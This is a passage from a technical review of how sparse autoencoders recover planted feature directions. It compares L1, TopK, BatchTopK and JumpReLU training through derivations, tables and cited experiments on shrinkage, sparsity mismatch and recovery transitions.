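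The hybrid did best with the true dictionary but gained almost nothing with a learned one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same pattern on planted data with strengths between 0 and 1, using FISTA, a fast iterative method for the L1 problem, for the search. With the true dictionary, FISTA's output correlation was at least 0.95 for every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 features. FISTA gave no meaningful improvement over a trained autoencoder's own encoder when it used that autoencoder's decoder. The researchers conclude that the decoder's learned columns are the main obstacle.

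They also learned dictionaries without an encoder, by alternating between FISTA and updates to the columns. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, the output correlation rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once there were 1,000 training samples. The autoencoders did not catch up even with more data. But with 5,000 features, the alternating method also learned poor columns, with an average cosine of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

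So replacing the encoder after training is not enough. The encoder can still cause some of the errors in the columns, because each column learns from the samples and strengths that the encoder assigns to it. O'Neill and colleagues got better directions with an MLP, which supports this explanation. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise argues that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each. However, the failure at 5,000 features shows that a method can infer codes accurately when given the right dictionary and still fail to learn that dictionary.

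### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, separates the effect of the sparsity level from the limits of the encoder. Its main planted features are orthogonal, so a linear encoder can measure every strength exactly and there is no amortisation gap. The autoencoder still learned blended directions when its L0 was below that of the data.

An example with two features shows why. Features 1 and 2 are orthogonal and fire at strength 1, the encoder rows equal the decoder columns, and only one latent may fire per sample. The table compares the true dictionary with one whose first column is rotated 32° towards feature 2.

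| Sample | Share of samples | Squared error, true columns | Squared error, column 1 turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 20% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Feature 2 alone | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both features | 20% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Neither feature | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.076 |

When both features fire but only one latent can, the true dictionary represents one feature and misses the other. The turned column captures most of both, but it introduces a smaller error when feature 1 fires alone. Training to reduce the average error therefore moves column 1 away from its true direction. If two latents could fire, the true columns would reconstruct every sample perfectly, while the turned column would still have an error of 0.28 whenever feature 1 fired alone.

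In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, feature 2 never fires without feature 1. Turning column 1 by 34° reduces the average error from 0.4 to 0.154. A dictionary with one column for feature 1 alone and another pointing halfway between the two features would be even more misleading, but it would have no error.

They also prove a general version for any number of orthogonal features, with a TopK encoder that shares its weights with the decoder and has no biases. If some samples have more than k active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error. Turning column i slightly towards feature j changes the average error at the rate

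−2 × P × E[cᵢcⱼ].

Here P is the probability that latent i fires while feature j is active but feature j's latent is left out. The expectation is the average product of the two strengths on those samples. The rate is negative, so gradient descent moves away from the true dictionary even if training starts there.

The theorem requires only that features sometimes fire together, but in the experiments, mixing also depended on whether the features were correlated. In the five-feature test described earlier, uncorrelated features did not mix even at an L0 of 1.8. The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference. It can add back the average amount of a missing feature to every sample, so mixing that feature into a decoder column helps only if the feature is missing more or less often than usual when the column's latent fires. Correlated features mixed more as L0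 fell to 1.7, and below that the columns hardly resembled the true features.

### Too many active latents

An L0 that is too high permits a different kind of blend. In the example with two orthogonal features, column 1 could instead point along d₁ − ½d₂. The autoencoder can still rebuild feature 1 exactly by adding half of d₂ back through latent 2, and a linear encoder can produce the required outputs for every sample. Both latents then fire when only feature 1 is active, so a limit on L0 that matches the data would exclude this solution.

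The true dictionary also reconstructs perfectly here, so reconstruction error doesn't push training away from it. This would explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still found many correct latents when they trained at an L0 of 18 on data whose true L0 was 11, but training at an L0 of 5 damaged every latent.

Changing L0 during training showed the same asymmetry. Lowering it gradually from 20 to 11 gave an autoencoder with the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many columns wrong. Starting with too many active latents is therefore safer than starting with too few.

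They ran most of these experiments with BatchTopK encoders and confirmed the dependence on L0 with JumpReLU. They did not test L1-trained ReLU or gated encoders. They also left out TopK, but expect it to behave like BatchTopK.

To look for the same problem in language models, they used the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns, which rises when many columns contain parts of the same features. On the planted data, this average was lowest at the true L0, and this roughly held when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. In autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell much below about 200. Small sets of latents also predicted properties of the text best at an L0 of around 200. Many publicly released autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The language-model curves were sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, so they are more useful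 for detecting an L0 that is much too low than for finding the right one.

### When sparse data rescue recovery

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, return to overlapping features. Their autoencoder uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, has no biases, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Their first theorem concerns directions that form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or the triangle with directions at 120°. It states that using the true directions as weights then minimises the reconstruction error. The outputs can still be wrong in two ways:

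- **Shrinking.** Features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, and feature 1 is orthogonal to both. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce outputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than feature 1.
- **Vanishing.** Three features are at 120° to one another. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce outputs of 0.3, 0 and 0.

This shrinking comes from interference, not an L1 penalty, and the encoder causes only part of it. In the opposite pair, strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 add up to the same vector as 0.2 and 0, so no method could tell them apart. In the triangle, equal amounts of all three features cancel out, so the input is the same as for strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Sparse coding could find those two active features, but the linear encoder finds only one.

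The first theorem holds for opposite pairs, where the true directions reconstruct every vector perfectly. It fails for the triangle if two features can fire together and there are extra latents, which the theorem allows. When two features fire at strength 1, the true directions reconstruct the vector at only half its length. Four latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes would reconstruct every vector in the plane perfectly, so the best reconstruction comes from the wrong dictionary. This makes the case for recovery even weaker than Cui and colleagues suggest.

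Their second theorem explains why recovery can nevertheless succeed. As features become extremely rare, almost every nonempty sample has only one active feature. If no two directions have a positive dot product, a ReLU encoder recovers that feature exactly, as it did for a single feature in the 120° example.

This requires much sparser data than most planted tests use. If features fire independently and an average of 0.1 are active per sample, 95% of the nonempty samples contain just one active feature. That share falls to 58% when the average is one and to 3% when it is five.

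According to a third theorem, the true dictionary is the only optimum in this limit when there are as many latents as features. The reversed autoencoder from the earlier table is a counterexample. If its encoder rows and decoder columns both equal −√2 times the true directions, it satisfies the theorem's conditions and reconstructs every single-feature sample perfectly. Extreme sparsity therefore makes recovery possible, but low reconstruction error alone doesn't ensure it.

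In a planted test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer features as the data became sparser. They tested only ReLU encoders. Their proofs also use ReLU, with brief remarks extending them to TopK and JumpReLU. They add that these two activations can also tolerate some positive dot products between features.

### What the activation can still change

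The main reply is that encoders with the same limit can still perform differently on data within it. For example, six features in two dimensions might be spaced 60° apart and fire one at a time, with strengths between 0.6 and 1. If each encoder row equals its feature's direction, an active feature gives its two neighbours scores of at most 0.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.55 and a TopK with k = 1 then both recover every strength exactly.

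No plain ReLU encoder can output the right strength for each feature and also keep that feature's latent at zero for its two neighbours. To output the right strength over the whole range, a latent needs a bias of zero and a dot product of 1 between its encoder row and its own feature. To output zero for the neighbours, its row needs a dot product of zero or less with each of them. These conditions conflict because the neighbours' directions add up to the feature's own direction, so their dot products with the row must add up to 1. A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would select the correct latent on every sample, and a refit could then restore the strengths.

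The activation also affects how easily training reaches a suitable L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wide range of penalty weights brought their JumpReLU encoders close to the true L0 of 11. A BatchTopK encoder, by contrast, keeps whatever average L0 the experimenter chooses. They credit the JumpReLU result to Anthropic's training method, which lets the gradient at each threshold reach the encoder's other parameters.

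On Gemma-2-2b, the two designs performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU latents predicted properties of the text much better at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds help.

The theorem on mixing implies another drawback of TopK's fixed budget. Even when k equals the L0 of the data, some samples usually have more than k active features, so the theorem still applies.

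When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the dictionaries of trained autoencoders as starting points for their alternating method, only the TopK dictionary gave it a clear head start. They trained all the autoencoders with the same decoder size and optimiser settings, so the choice of activation had affected the dictionary columns themselves.

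## Does shrinkage damage the learned directions or only the reported strengths?

Defenders and critics of the L1 penalty agree that it lowers an autoencoder's reported strengths, but disagree about its effect on the decoder. If the decoder columns are right, refitting the strengths after training can repair them. If shrinkage also changes the columns' directions, L1 training learns the wrong dictionary, and a refit cannot fix that because it doesn't change the columns.

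### The pull on a decoder column

As shown earlier, the residual that shrinkage leaves turns each column towards the features that fire alongside it, even if every column starts at its true direction. If the encoder returns the best L1 code with the correct support and the features are orthogonal, this residual is λ times the sum of the active directions:

r = λ × (sum of dᵢ over the active features).

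If feature i is present a fraction q of the times that feature j fires, the average pull on column j towards dᵢ is λq per unit of output.

The sideways pull on each column depends on the cosine ρ between two features that fire together. It equals λ√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)), which is 0.58λ at ρ = 0.5 and 1.73λ at ρ = −0.5.

The column turns until the gain on joint firings no longer outweighs the added error when its feature fires alone. For example, suppose two orthogonal features have strength 1, λ is 0.1 and there is no decoder bias. Samples with only feature 1, only feature 2 and both features are equally common. If both columns turn by the same angle, the loss is lowest when each has turned 4.6° towards the other. Each column's cosine with its true direction is still 0.997, so both features would count as found under any recovery threshold below that. But a refit gives each feature a strength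 of 0.93 instead of 1 when they fire together. If joint samples are three times as common as samples with either feature alone, the angle grows to 10.5° and the refitted strengths fall to 0.86.

Shrinkage therefore affects directions, but only slightly when λ is small compared with the features' strengths. To first order, the angle in radians is λ divided by the strength, times the ratio of joint firings to solo firings.

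### When a decoder bias cancels the pull

Training adjusts the decoder bias until the average residual is zero. Suppose the features are orthogonal and feature i fires with probability p. The residual along dᵢ is λ when the feature fires. When it is absent, the residual is −λp/(1 − p), because the bias has added some of dᵢ that doesn't belong there. The average pull on column j towards dᵢ then becomes

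λ(q − p)/(1 − p).

The table gives the pull for p = 0.2.

| Share of feature j's firings that include feature i | Pull without a bias | Pull with a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 0 | −0.25λ |
| 0.2 (independent) | 0.2λ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5λ | 0.375λ |
| 1 (always together) | λ | λ |

If the autoencoder has a bias, shrinkage distorts the learned directions only when features are correlated. The columns for two features move apart if the features are negatively correlated and closer together if they are positively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same signs of mixing in BatchTopK autoencoders with too low an L0. The cause there was too few active latents rather than activations that were too weak, but both leave a residual that depends on which other features are active.

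The cancellation is exact only for orthogonal directions. If two independent features have a cosine of −0.5 and each fires 20% of the time, the bias reduces the pull from 0.35λ to 0.16λ. At a cosine of 0.5, it turns a pull of 0.12λ into a push of 0.06λ. Planted tests with independently firing features may therefore underestimate the damage L1 training does on correlated data.

### Symmetric signs and the classical theorems

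In older work on dictionary learning, strengths are usually positive or negative with equal probability. Half of the joint firings then pull column 1 towards d₂, and the other half pull it towards −d₂. These pulls cancel for orthogonal features, so with symmetric signs the damage comes only from overlap between directions. At a cosine of 0.5, the pull is 0.58λ towards d₂ and 1.73λ towards −d₂, so joint firings push the column away from d₂ by 0.58λ on average.

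*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that the average L1 loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary if the directions overlap little enough. The proof assumes that each sample contains k features chosen at random, with uncorrelated signs and strengths of at least 4λ. The bound on the distance between the minimum and the true dictionary is proportional to λ divided by the average strength, and to a measure of how much the directions overlap. With orthonormal directions and sparse enough samples, the minimum is exactly at the true dictionary. If the directions overlap but there is no noise, a small enough λ brings the minimum arbitrarily close to the true dictionary.

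The theorem doesn't cover most of the planted tests discussed here. Nonnegative strengths all have the same sign, which violates the assumption about signs. The overlap condition also requires the absolute cosines between any direction and any k others to add up to at most ¼. For 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and k = 5, as in the early Conjecture test, the five largest of these cosines for a typical direction add up to about 0.9. The theorem also establishes only that a good minimum exists, not that training reaches it.

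Tolooshams and Ba tested the displacement directly, also with symmetric signs. They planted 1,500 directions in 1,000 dimensions, with 20 active per sample, and trained their multi-pass encoder. With a fixed λ, the learned dictionary stopped short of the true one. It converged to the true one when they replaced the shrinking threshold with a hard one, which leaves the surviving strengths unchanged, and also when λ fell from pass to pass. Their theorem for a fixed λ leaves a squared column error proportional to λ², so the error itself is proportional to λ, as in the derivation above. The hard-threshold result is good evidence that shrinkage itself moves the columns, because the hard threshold changed only how the encoder treats strengths. It is less informative about ordinary autoencoders, whose single pass leaves interference in the residual even without a penalty.

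### From a small turn to a merged column

These small turns leave each latent matched to one feature, but the L1 penalty can also favor merging features. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (2026) derives conditions that every optimum of the L1 problem must satisfy when outputs are nonnegative and the decoder has a bias. Like Gribonval and colleagues, Dorrell assumes that each sample gets its best possible code, not one computed by a one-pass encoder.

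Two sparse, independent features satisfy the main condition whatever the cosine between their directions, so their latents can stay separate. Features that are never both absent can fail it if their directions are strongly aligned. A parent and child feature always fail it unless their directions are identical. For example, if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, no two latents in the optimal dictionary fire exactly as these two features do. In small planted tests with two latents, Dorrell found substantial mixing only where the condition predicted it. The condition also seems to describe real autoencoders. None of 14 million pairs of latents in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small violated it.

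Shrinkage is not the only possible cause of the failure for parents and children. A penalty on the number of active latents would also favour one column for the parent alone and another for the parent and child together, at least when their strengths keep a fixed ratio.

The L1 penalty favors combining features into a single column, and spare latents make this easier. Dorrell shows that a wide enough dictionary can reach a global optimum in which each data point uses only one latent. An L1-trained autoencoder with far more latents than features can therefore learn columns for common combinations of features, even if λ is too small to cause much shrinkage.

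### L1 and TopK on the same known directions

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared L1 with TopK on data whose directions were known but not chosen by hand. A small network compressed 32 inputs into 8 numbers and reconstructed the inputs from them. Each input was zero 95% of the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The training loss gave later inputs less weight, and the network dropped the 10 least important and represented the other 22 well. The network's weights give the true directions of those 22 features.

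Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional vectors, using three seeds per setting. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The values of λ below are half of those in Bal's paper because Bal's loss omits the factor of one half.

| Method | Setting | L0 | Squared error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
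|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 0.0015 | 14.68 | 0.0031 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| L1 | λ = 0.005 | 10.69 | 0.0033 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| L1 | λ = 0.015 | 7.90 | 0.0052 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| L1 | λ = 0.05 | 4.42 | 0.0143 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.0003 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.0006 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| TopK | k = 6 | 6.00 | 0.0017 | 0.53 ± 0.13 |
| TopK | k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.0106 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

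At an L0 near 4, TopK recovered all 22 features with every seed, while L1 recovered about 17 on average. This suggests that L1 training learns worse directions, but the other results in the table weaken that evidence.

The two autoencoders had slightly different L0s, and recovery changes quickly with L0 in this range. Linear interpolation between the TopK results at L0s of 4 and 6 gives a recovery of about 0.90 at L1's value of 4.42, so the mismatch may account for almost half of the gap. At an L0 of 6, interpolating the L1 results gives 0.54, compared with 0.53 for TopK. At 9, the figures are 0.25 for L1 and 0.23 for TopK. TopK reconstructs much better at these levels, but it doesn't recover more features.

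Recovery under L1 also improved as the penalty grew, because a larger λ lowers L0 as well as increasing shrinkage. If shrinkage were the main cause of wrong directions, the strongest penalty should have produced the worst dictionary, but it produced the best. Only about 1.1 of the 22 represented features are active on an average sample, so every autoencoder in the table activated far too many latents per sample. Neither method had a setting near the right sparsity, where comparing directions would be most useful.

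The lowest scores are also close to chance. In 8 dimensions, 128 random columns would match about 11% of the features at this threshold, and TopK with k = 13 did no better.

The comparison is also limited to two activations, with no gated, BatchTopK or JumpReLU encoder. The TopK autoencoders had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, so the activation may not be the only relevant difference. Three seeds may not capture all of the variation. When Bal retrained the same TopK configurations with deterministic, single-threaded code, the k = 13 autoencoder recovered 18 of the 22 features, compared with an original average of 0.11, or between two and three features. That change is much larger than the gap between L1 and TopK at an L0 of 4, and the rerun did not include an L1 autoencoder.

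### Perfect columns that never fire

The rerun also showed that the count of recovered directions includes some whose latents never fire for their features. Bal presented each feature alone on 500 samples and checked whether its matched latent fired. In the k = 4 autoencoder, all 22 features had a matching column, but two of the matched latents never fired for their features, despite absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In the k = 13 autoencoder, the same was true for 3 of the 18 recovered features.

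Opposite feature pairs explain these cases. The small network had placed features 1 and 8 in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. This is efficient when two features rarely fire together, because the network's output ReLU removes the negative interference. One latent pointed along feature 1 and fired on every sample containing it. Since the score ignored signs, it also counted this latent as the best match for feature 8. But feature 8 gives the latent a negative pre-activation, which the encoder sets to zero.

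When Bal forced this latent to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose and its other outputs changed little. So the column can be used to write feature 8 into the reconstruction, even though the latent can't detect it.

Bal's conclusion that better training cannot remove this failure, because the autoencoder has correctly learned one latent for the shared line, seems too strong. If nothing reconstructed these two features, the squared error would rise by about 0.03, assuming their directions have length close to one. The original k = 4 autoencoders had an average error of 0.011. Unless the rerun reconstructed much worse, other latents must have been representing the two features. Dorrell also finds that when values along a line spread to both sides of zero, the L1 optimum has two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for each side. With 128 latents, there is room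 for both. A signed match could have paired each feature with a latent that responds to it, if one existed.

The original runs gave a more dramatic figure. In the k = 13 autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired for their features, but only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90, so most were poor matches. In a small check on GPT-2, which used a threshold of 0.5 and directions estimated from example texts, one of seven matched latents was silent.

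Bal did not run this test on L1 autoencoders, but their outputs are also nonnegative, so opposite pairs would cause the same scoring error. These silent latents are therefore evidence against using unsigned cosine to measure recovery, but not evidence about whether shrinkage damages directions.

### How much of the gap a refit closes

To measure shrinkage separately, Bal refitted the strengths on 5,000 new samples, following the language-model test by Gao and colleagues.

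| Autoencoder | L0 | Average change in strength | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.05 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 strengths were clearly too low, while the TopK strengths had no average bias. TopK's error still fell by almost two thirds, so some of its strengths were too high and others too low.

Applying these reductions to the earlier average errors gives about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. After the refit, the L1 autoencoder would reconstruct better than TopK even though it recovered fewer features, partly because its L0 is slightly higher and it can use more latents on difficult samples. Shrinkage is thus enough to explain the whole reconstruction gap at this sparsity. The refit can't change the recovery gap, since the columns stay fixed.

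The pull on the columns is also too weak to explain that gap. In Bal's data, the average strength is about 0.5, and when one feature fires, any other given feature is present only 5% of the time. At λ = 0.05, with one latent per feature and directions of length one, each other feature would turn a column by about 0.2°. Even if all 21 others pulled the same way, the column would turn by only about 5°, and it must be 26° off to miss the 0.90 threshold. L1 more likely missed those features because of the excess L0, the many spare latents or variation between training runs.

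On language models, correcting the strengths closes less of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that refitting the strengths removed only part of the difference in error between ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of L1-trained autoencoders on a one-layer model and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the overall shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement from gated training. They conclude that gated autoencoders learn better encoder and decoder directions.

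That conclusion is plausible, but these experiments can't separate the decoder's effect from the encoder's, because holding the selected latents fixed preserves any mistakes in selecting them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that L1-trained autoencoders often have many weak activations, which raise L0 without improving the reconstruction much, and that pruning these might close some of the gap. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that it was sometimes better to train a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and apply TopK or a fixed threshold afterwards than to reach the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. A weaker penalty turns the decoder columns less, but the later step also selects latents differently, so the improvement could come from either change.

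## Which activation gives a sharper transition from failure to recovery?

As planted data become denser or the dictionary grows, an autoencoder goes from recovering nearly every feature to recovering almost none. Activations can differ in where this transition occurs and how steep it is. The location matters more in practice, because an activation with a later transition works on harder data, while a steeper transition only means that recovery fails more suddenly. Steepness also depends on the size of the test and on how the experimenter defines recovery, which makes it harder to compare.

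### What makes a transition look steep

A cosine threshold can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose the features' matched cosines are spread evenly over a range 0.1 wide, and the whole range moves up as the penalty changes. The share of features above a threshold of 0.8 then climbs from 0% to 100% while the average cosine rises only from 0.75 to 0.85.

Requiring recovery of the whole dictionary has an even stronger effect. If each of 256 features has an independent 99% chance of recovery, all 256 are recovered in only 8% of runs. At 99.9% per feature, all are recovered in 77% of runs. This criterion makes the transition steeper and moves it towards easier data.

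The slopes of the L1 and TopK recovery curves are comparable only when both are plotted against the same variable, such as the measured L0 or the number of active planted features. In Bal's test, recovery under both activations changed fastest at the lowest L0 values. Plotting L1 results against λ and TopK results against k would stretch these changes by different amounts.

### How many active features one score can separate

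All the encoders discussed here select latents from linear scores, so they share a limit on how many active features they can tell apart from absent ones. A rough version of the limit takes three steps:

1. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, the directions are random, and each encoder row equals its feature's direction. The score of an absent feature is pure interference, which is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(k/D).
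2. The largest of N such scores is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero, or √(2k ln N / D).
3. If every active feature scored exactly 1, a threshold just below 1 would separate the two groups as long as this largest score stayed below 1.

The condition is therefore

k < D/(2 ln N).

Active features also receive interference from each other, so the lowest of their k scores is typically about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below 1. Leaving room for both extremes gives a stricter condition:

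k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(N − k)))² < D.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit is correct to leading order in large problems with random Gaussian directions and features that are either on or off. In small problems, √(2 ln N) overstates the typical largest score, so the paper uses exact quantiles of the normal distribution for finite sizes. The table gives the largest workable k under each version.

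| Size of the test | Active scores exactly 1 | Active scores fluctuate | Fluctuating, with exact quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 64, N = 256 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 5 |
| D = 768, N = 16,384 | 40 | 17 | 25 |

The small test exceeds all three limits when eight features are active. Separating eight of 256 features would take about 115 dimensions by the exact quantiles and 230 by the leading-order formula.

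If the encoder rows already equal the true directions, the critical dimension below which perfect selection fails is, to leading order, the same for every activation. A ReLU with a bias of −θ and a JumpReLU with a threshold of θ select the same latents. TopK can adapt its cutoff to each sample, but it selects the right latents only if every active latent scores higher than every absent one. Li and colleagues show that below the critical dimension, no shared threshold works, even one chosen after seeing the scores, so this limit applies to TopK too.

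These figures are only rough guides for a trained autoencoder. Training can find better rows than the true directions, although the earlier bound on interference would raise the first limit for the small test only from 5.8 to 7.7. Weak features lower the limit because stronger ones interfere with them more. The condition also requires the encoder to select features perfectly on a typical sample, but an encoder that makes a few mistakes per sample may still learn accurate columns.

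Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove a guarantee with the same scaling. A single ReLU layer with suitable biases finds the support of a random on-off code with high probability when k is well below D/ln N, provided the directions cover the space evenly and overlap little. For unit-length directions that do this, the guaranteed k is

D × (1/(8 ln(2N/ε)) − μ/6),

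where ε is the allowed chance of failure and μ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.2, which makes the expression negative. The theorem then guarantees nothing, so it supports the scaling but not the specific numbers above. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show that if an adversary may choose which features fire, the limit falls to roughly √D.

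The highest score among absent features and the lowest among active ones vary between samples, so the dimension needed to separate them varies too. This limits how steep the transition can be. The standard deviation of that dimension is about a third of its average with eight of 256 features active, about a fifth with 17 of 16,384, and about a tenth with 1,000 of a million. A small planted test will therefore show a gradual transition with any activation.

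The curve steepens slowly in Li and colleagues' simulations. Their networks compute logical functions of two or three features, such as whether two given features are both active. With 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, the networks got every output right on at most 3.8% of samples at 90% of the critical dimension. At 120%, they did so on 83% to 98% of samples, depending on the function.

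Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found a related transition in small networks that learn their own feature directions. These networks compress 10,000 features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them with one ReLU layer. Below a critical dimension of order k ln(N/k), some features are barely represented, even though all are equally common and important. The share of features represented rises continuously to 100% as the dimension grows, and the transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of large networks.

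Guo and colleagues point out that the critical dimension scales like the limit for decoding by one thresholding step. If language models behave similarly, they may not store more features than one such step can decode. Planted tests far beyond that limit would then be harder than recovering features from a real language model. But the toy networks must decode their features with a single ReLU layer, while a language model has many layers to separate them.

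### What a search can do when it knows the dictionary

An algorithm that searches for each sample's code can succeed well beyond the limit for a single score. This problem is known as compressed sensing, in which the directions are known and only the code is missing. David Donoho and Jared Tanner worked out when an L1 search succeeds, meaning that the true code has the smallest total strength of all the codes that reproduce the vector exactly. In large problems with random directions, success goes from almost certain to almost impossible as k crosses a limit.

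Li and colleagues quote the result for very sparse, nonnegative codes, which need about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions. When ln k is small compared with ln N, this is close to the number a single threshold needs, so searching gains little. The difference grows as the data become denser.

Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka (2009), in *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization*, derived the limits for three penalties with the replica method, a calculation from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not fully rigorous. For the two sizes above, their formulas give these limits on k:

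| Penalty minimised | D = 64, N = 256 | D = 768, N = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (L2) | fails | fails |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | about 17 | about 116 |
| Number of nonzero entries (L0) | below 64 | below 768 |

The L1 limits are roughly three to seven times the leading-order limits for one score. Kabashima and colleagues used strengths of both signs, but found that the limit doesn't depend on how the nonzero strengths vary. If the true strengths are nonnegative, restricting the search to nonnegative codes cannot make recovery worse.

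The L0 row is weak evidence for JumpReLU, even though the L0 penalty leads to its activation function. Zhu and colleagues note that signal processing researchers know the biased ReLU as soft thresholding and the JumpReLU as hard thresholding, and both functions appear in the replica calculation. The jump in the hard threshold makes the L0 solution unstable, so Kabashima and colleagues don't consider that part of their analysis valid. Finding the true L0 minimum is also computationally infeasible in general. An L1 search is more practical because it runs in reasonable time and its predicted limit is stable.

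They checked the L1 prediction on very small problems, with N between 10 and 30 and half of the entries nonzero. After a million trials at each size, they extrapolated the critical ratio D/N to infinite size and got 0.83165, compared with the predicted 0.83129. Repeating planted tests of autoencoders at several sizes could likewise separate the transition's location from finite-size blurring.

Maleki and Donoho (2009), in *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, ranked practical search algorithms by the location of their transitions. The algorithms included iterative soft and hard thresholding, which repeatedly correct the code and then apply a threshold. They used several years of processor time to tune each class of algorithm until its transition lay as far out as possible. Without this tuning, a difference between soft and hard thresholds could reflect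 a bad setting for one of them. Comparisons of autoencoders need the same tuning because λ, k and the bandwidth can all move the transition.

The tuned transitions were the same for several kinds of random matrix, but could differ for one highly structured kind. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of a Typical Reconstruction Limit of Compressed Sensing* (2010) finds a single L1 limit for all matrices whose distribution doesn't change under rotation, and warns that other matrices can have different limits. Neither result applies to a partly trained decoder, because its columns are far from random.

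The larger obstacle is that an autoencoder has to learn the dictionary. A wrong column causes wrong selections, and those selections supply the column's training signal. So a method with the better threshold for a known dictionary could still be worse at learning one.

### An L1 grid with no recovery

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) looks for the transition in autoencoders trained with a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty. The experiment follows a protocol from a research agenda by Lionel Levine, who wanted to know when autoencoders recover a planted dictionary and when they merge features that fire together.

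The generator uses 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions, and divides them into 128 pairs. A feature normally fires on one sample in 32, at a strength drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. In a fraction γ of the pairs, the second feature becomes a child that can fire only when its parent does, which lowers its rate to one sample in 1,024. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the average number of active features falls from 8 to 4.1, so the data become sparser as well as more nested.

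The full grid has 11 values of γ, five penalties from λ = 0.0001 to 0.01, and dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 latents. The loss has the same form as in this report, but the autoencoder has no decoder bias. Plascencia trained 20 autoencoders in each of ten cells under the exact protocol, which computes every update from all 262,144 training samples. Full recovery required a one-to-one match in which every feature had a signed cosine of at least 0.95 with its matched column.

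None of the 200 autoencoders recovered the dictionary, and none contained a latent that met the protocol's definition of a merged pair. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible feature matches reached 0.95. The reconstructions were still almost perfect, with a squared error of at most about 0.1% of the data's squared length. Plascencia calls this combination of accurate reconstruction, poor directions and dense codes a diffuse phase.

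The next table shows the effect of the penalty with 256 latents and half of the pairs nested. The data have an L0 of 6.1.

| λ | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Features matched at 0.95 | L0 of the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.0% | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.1% | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.1% | 78 |
| 0.003 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 0.5% | 115 |
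| 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 122 |

The median best cosine for 256 random columns would be about 0.34, so training moved the columns towards the true features, and brought them closest at λ = 0.003. A plot of full recovery would not show this, because it would be flat at zero.

Across the ten cells, the fraction of latents active on a sample was 10 to 28 times the fraction of features active in the data. The lowest ratio came from the dictionary with 512 latents, which has twice as many latents as features, so the number of active latents in that cell was about 20 times the number of active features. That cell also had the highest share of matched features, 3.6%, compared with 0.1% for 256 latents at the same λ and γ.

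Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations for the failure, using the cell with the highest median cosine:

- **Too little training.** Doubling the number of updates from 200,000 to 400,000 raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.
- **An unusual optimiser.** Training on random batches of 4,096 samples, as researchers normally do, gave a median of 0.739 and still no full recovery. It ran 64 times faster.

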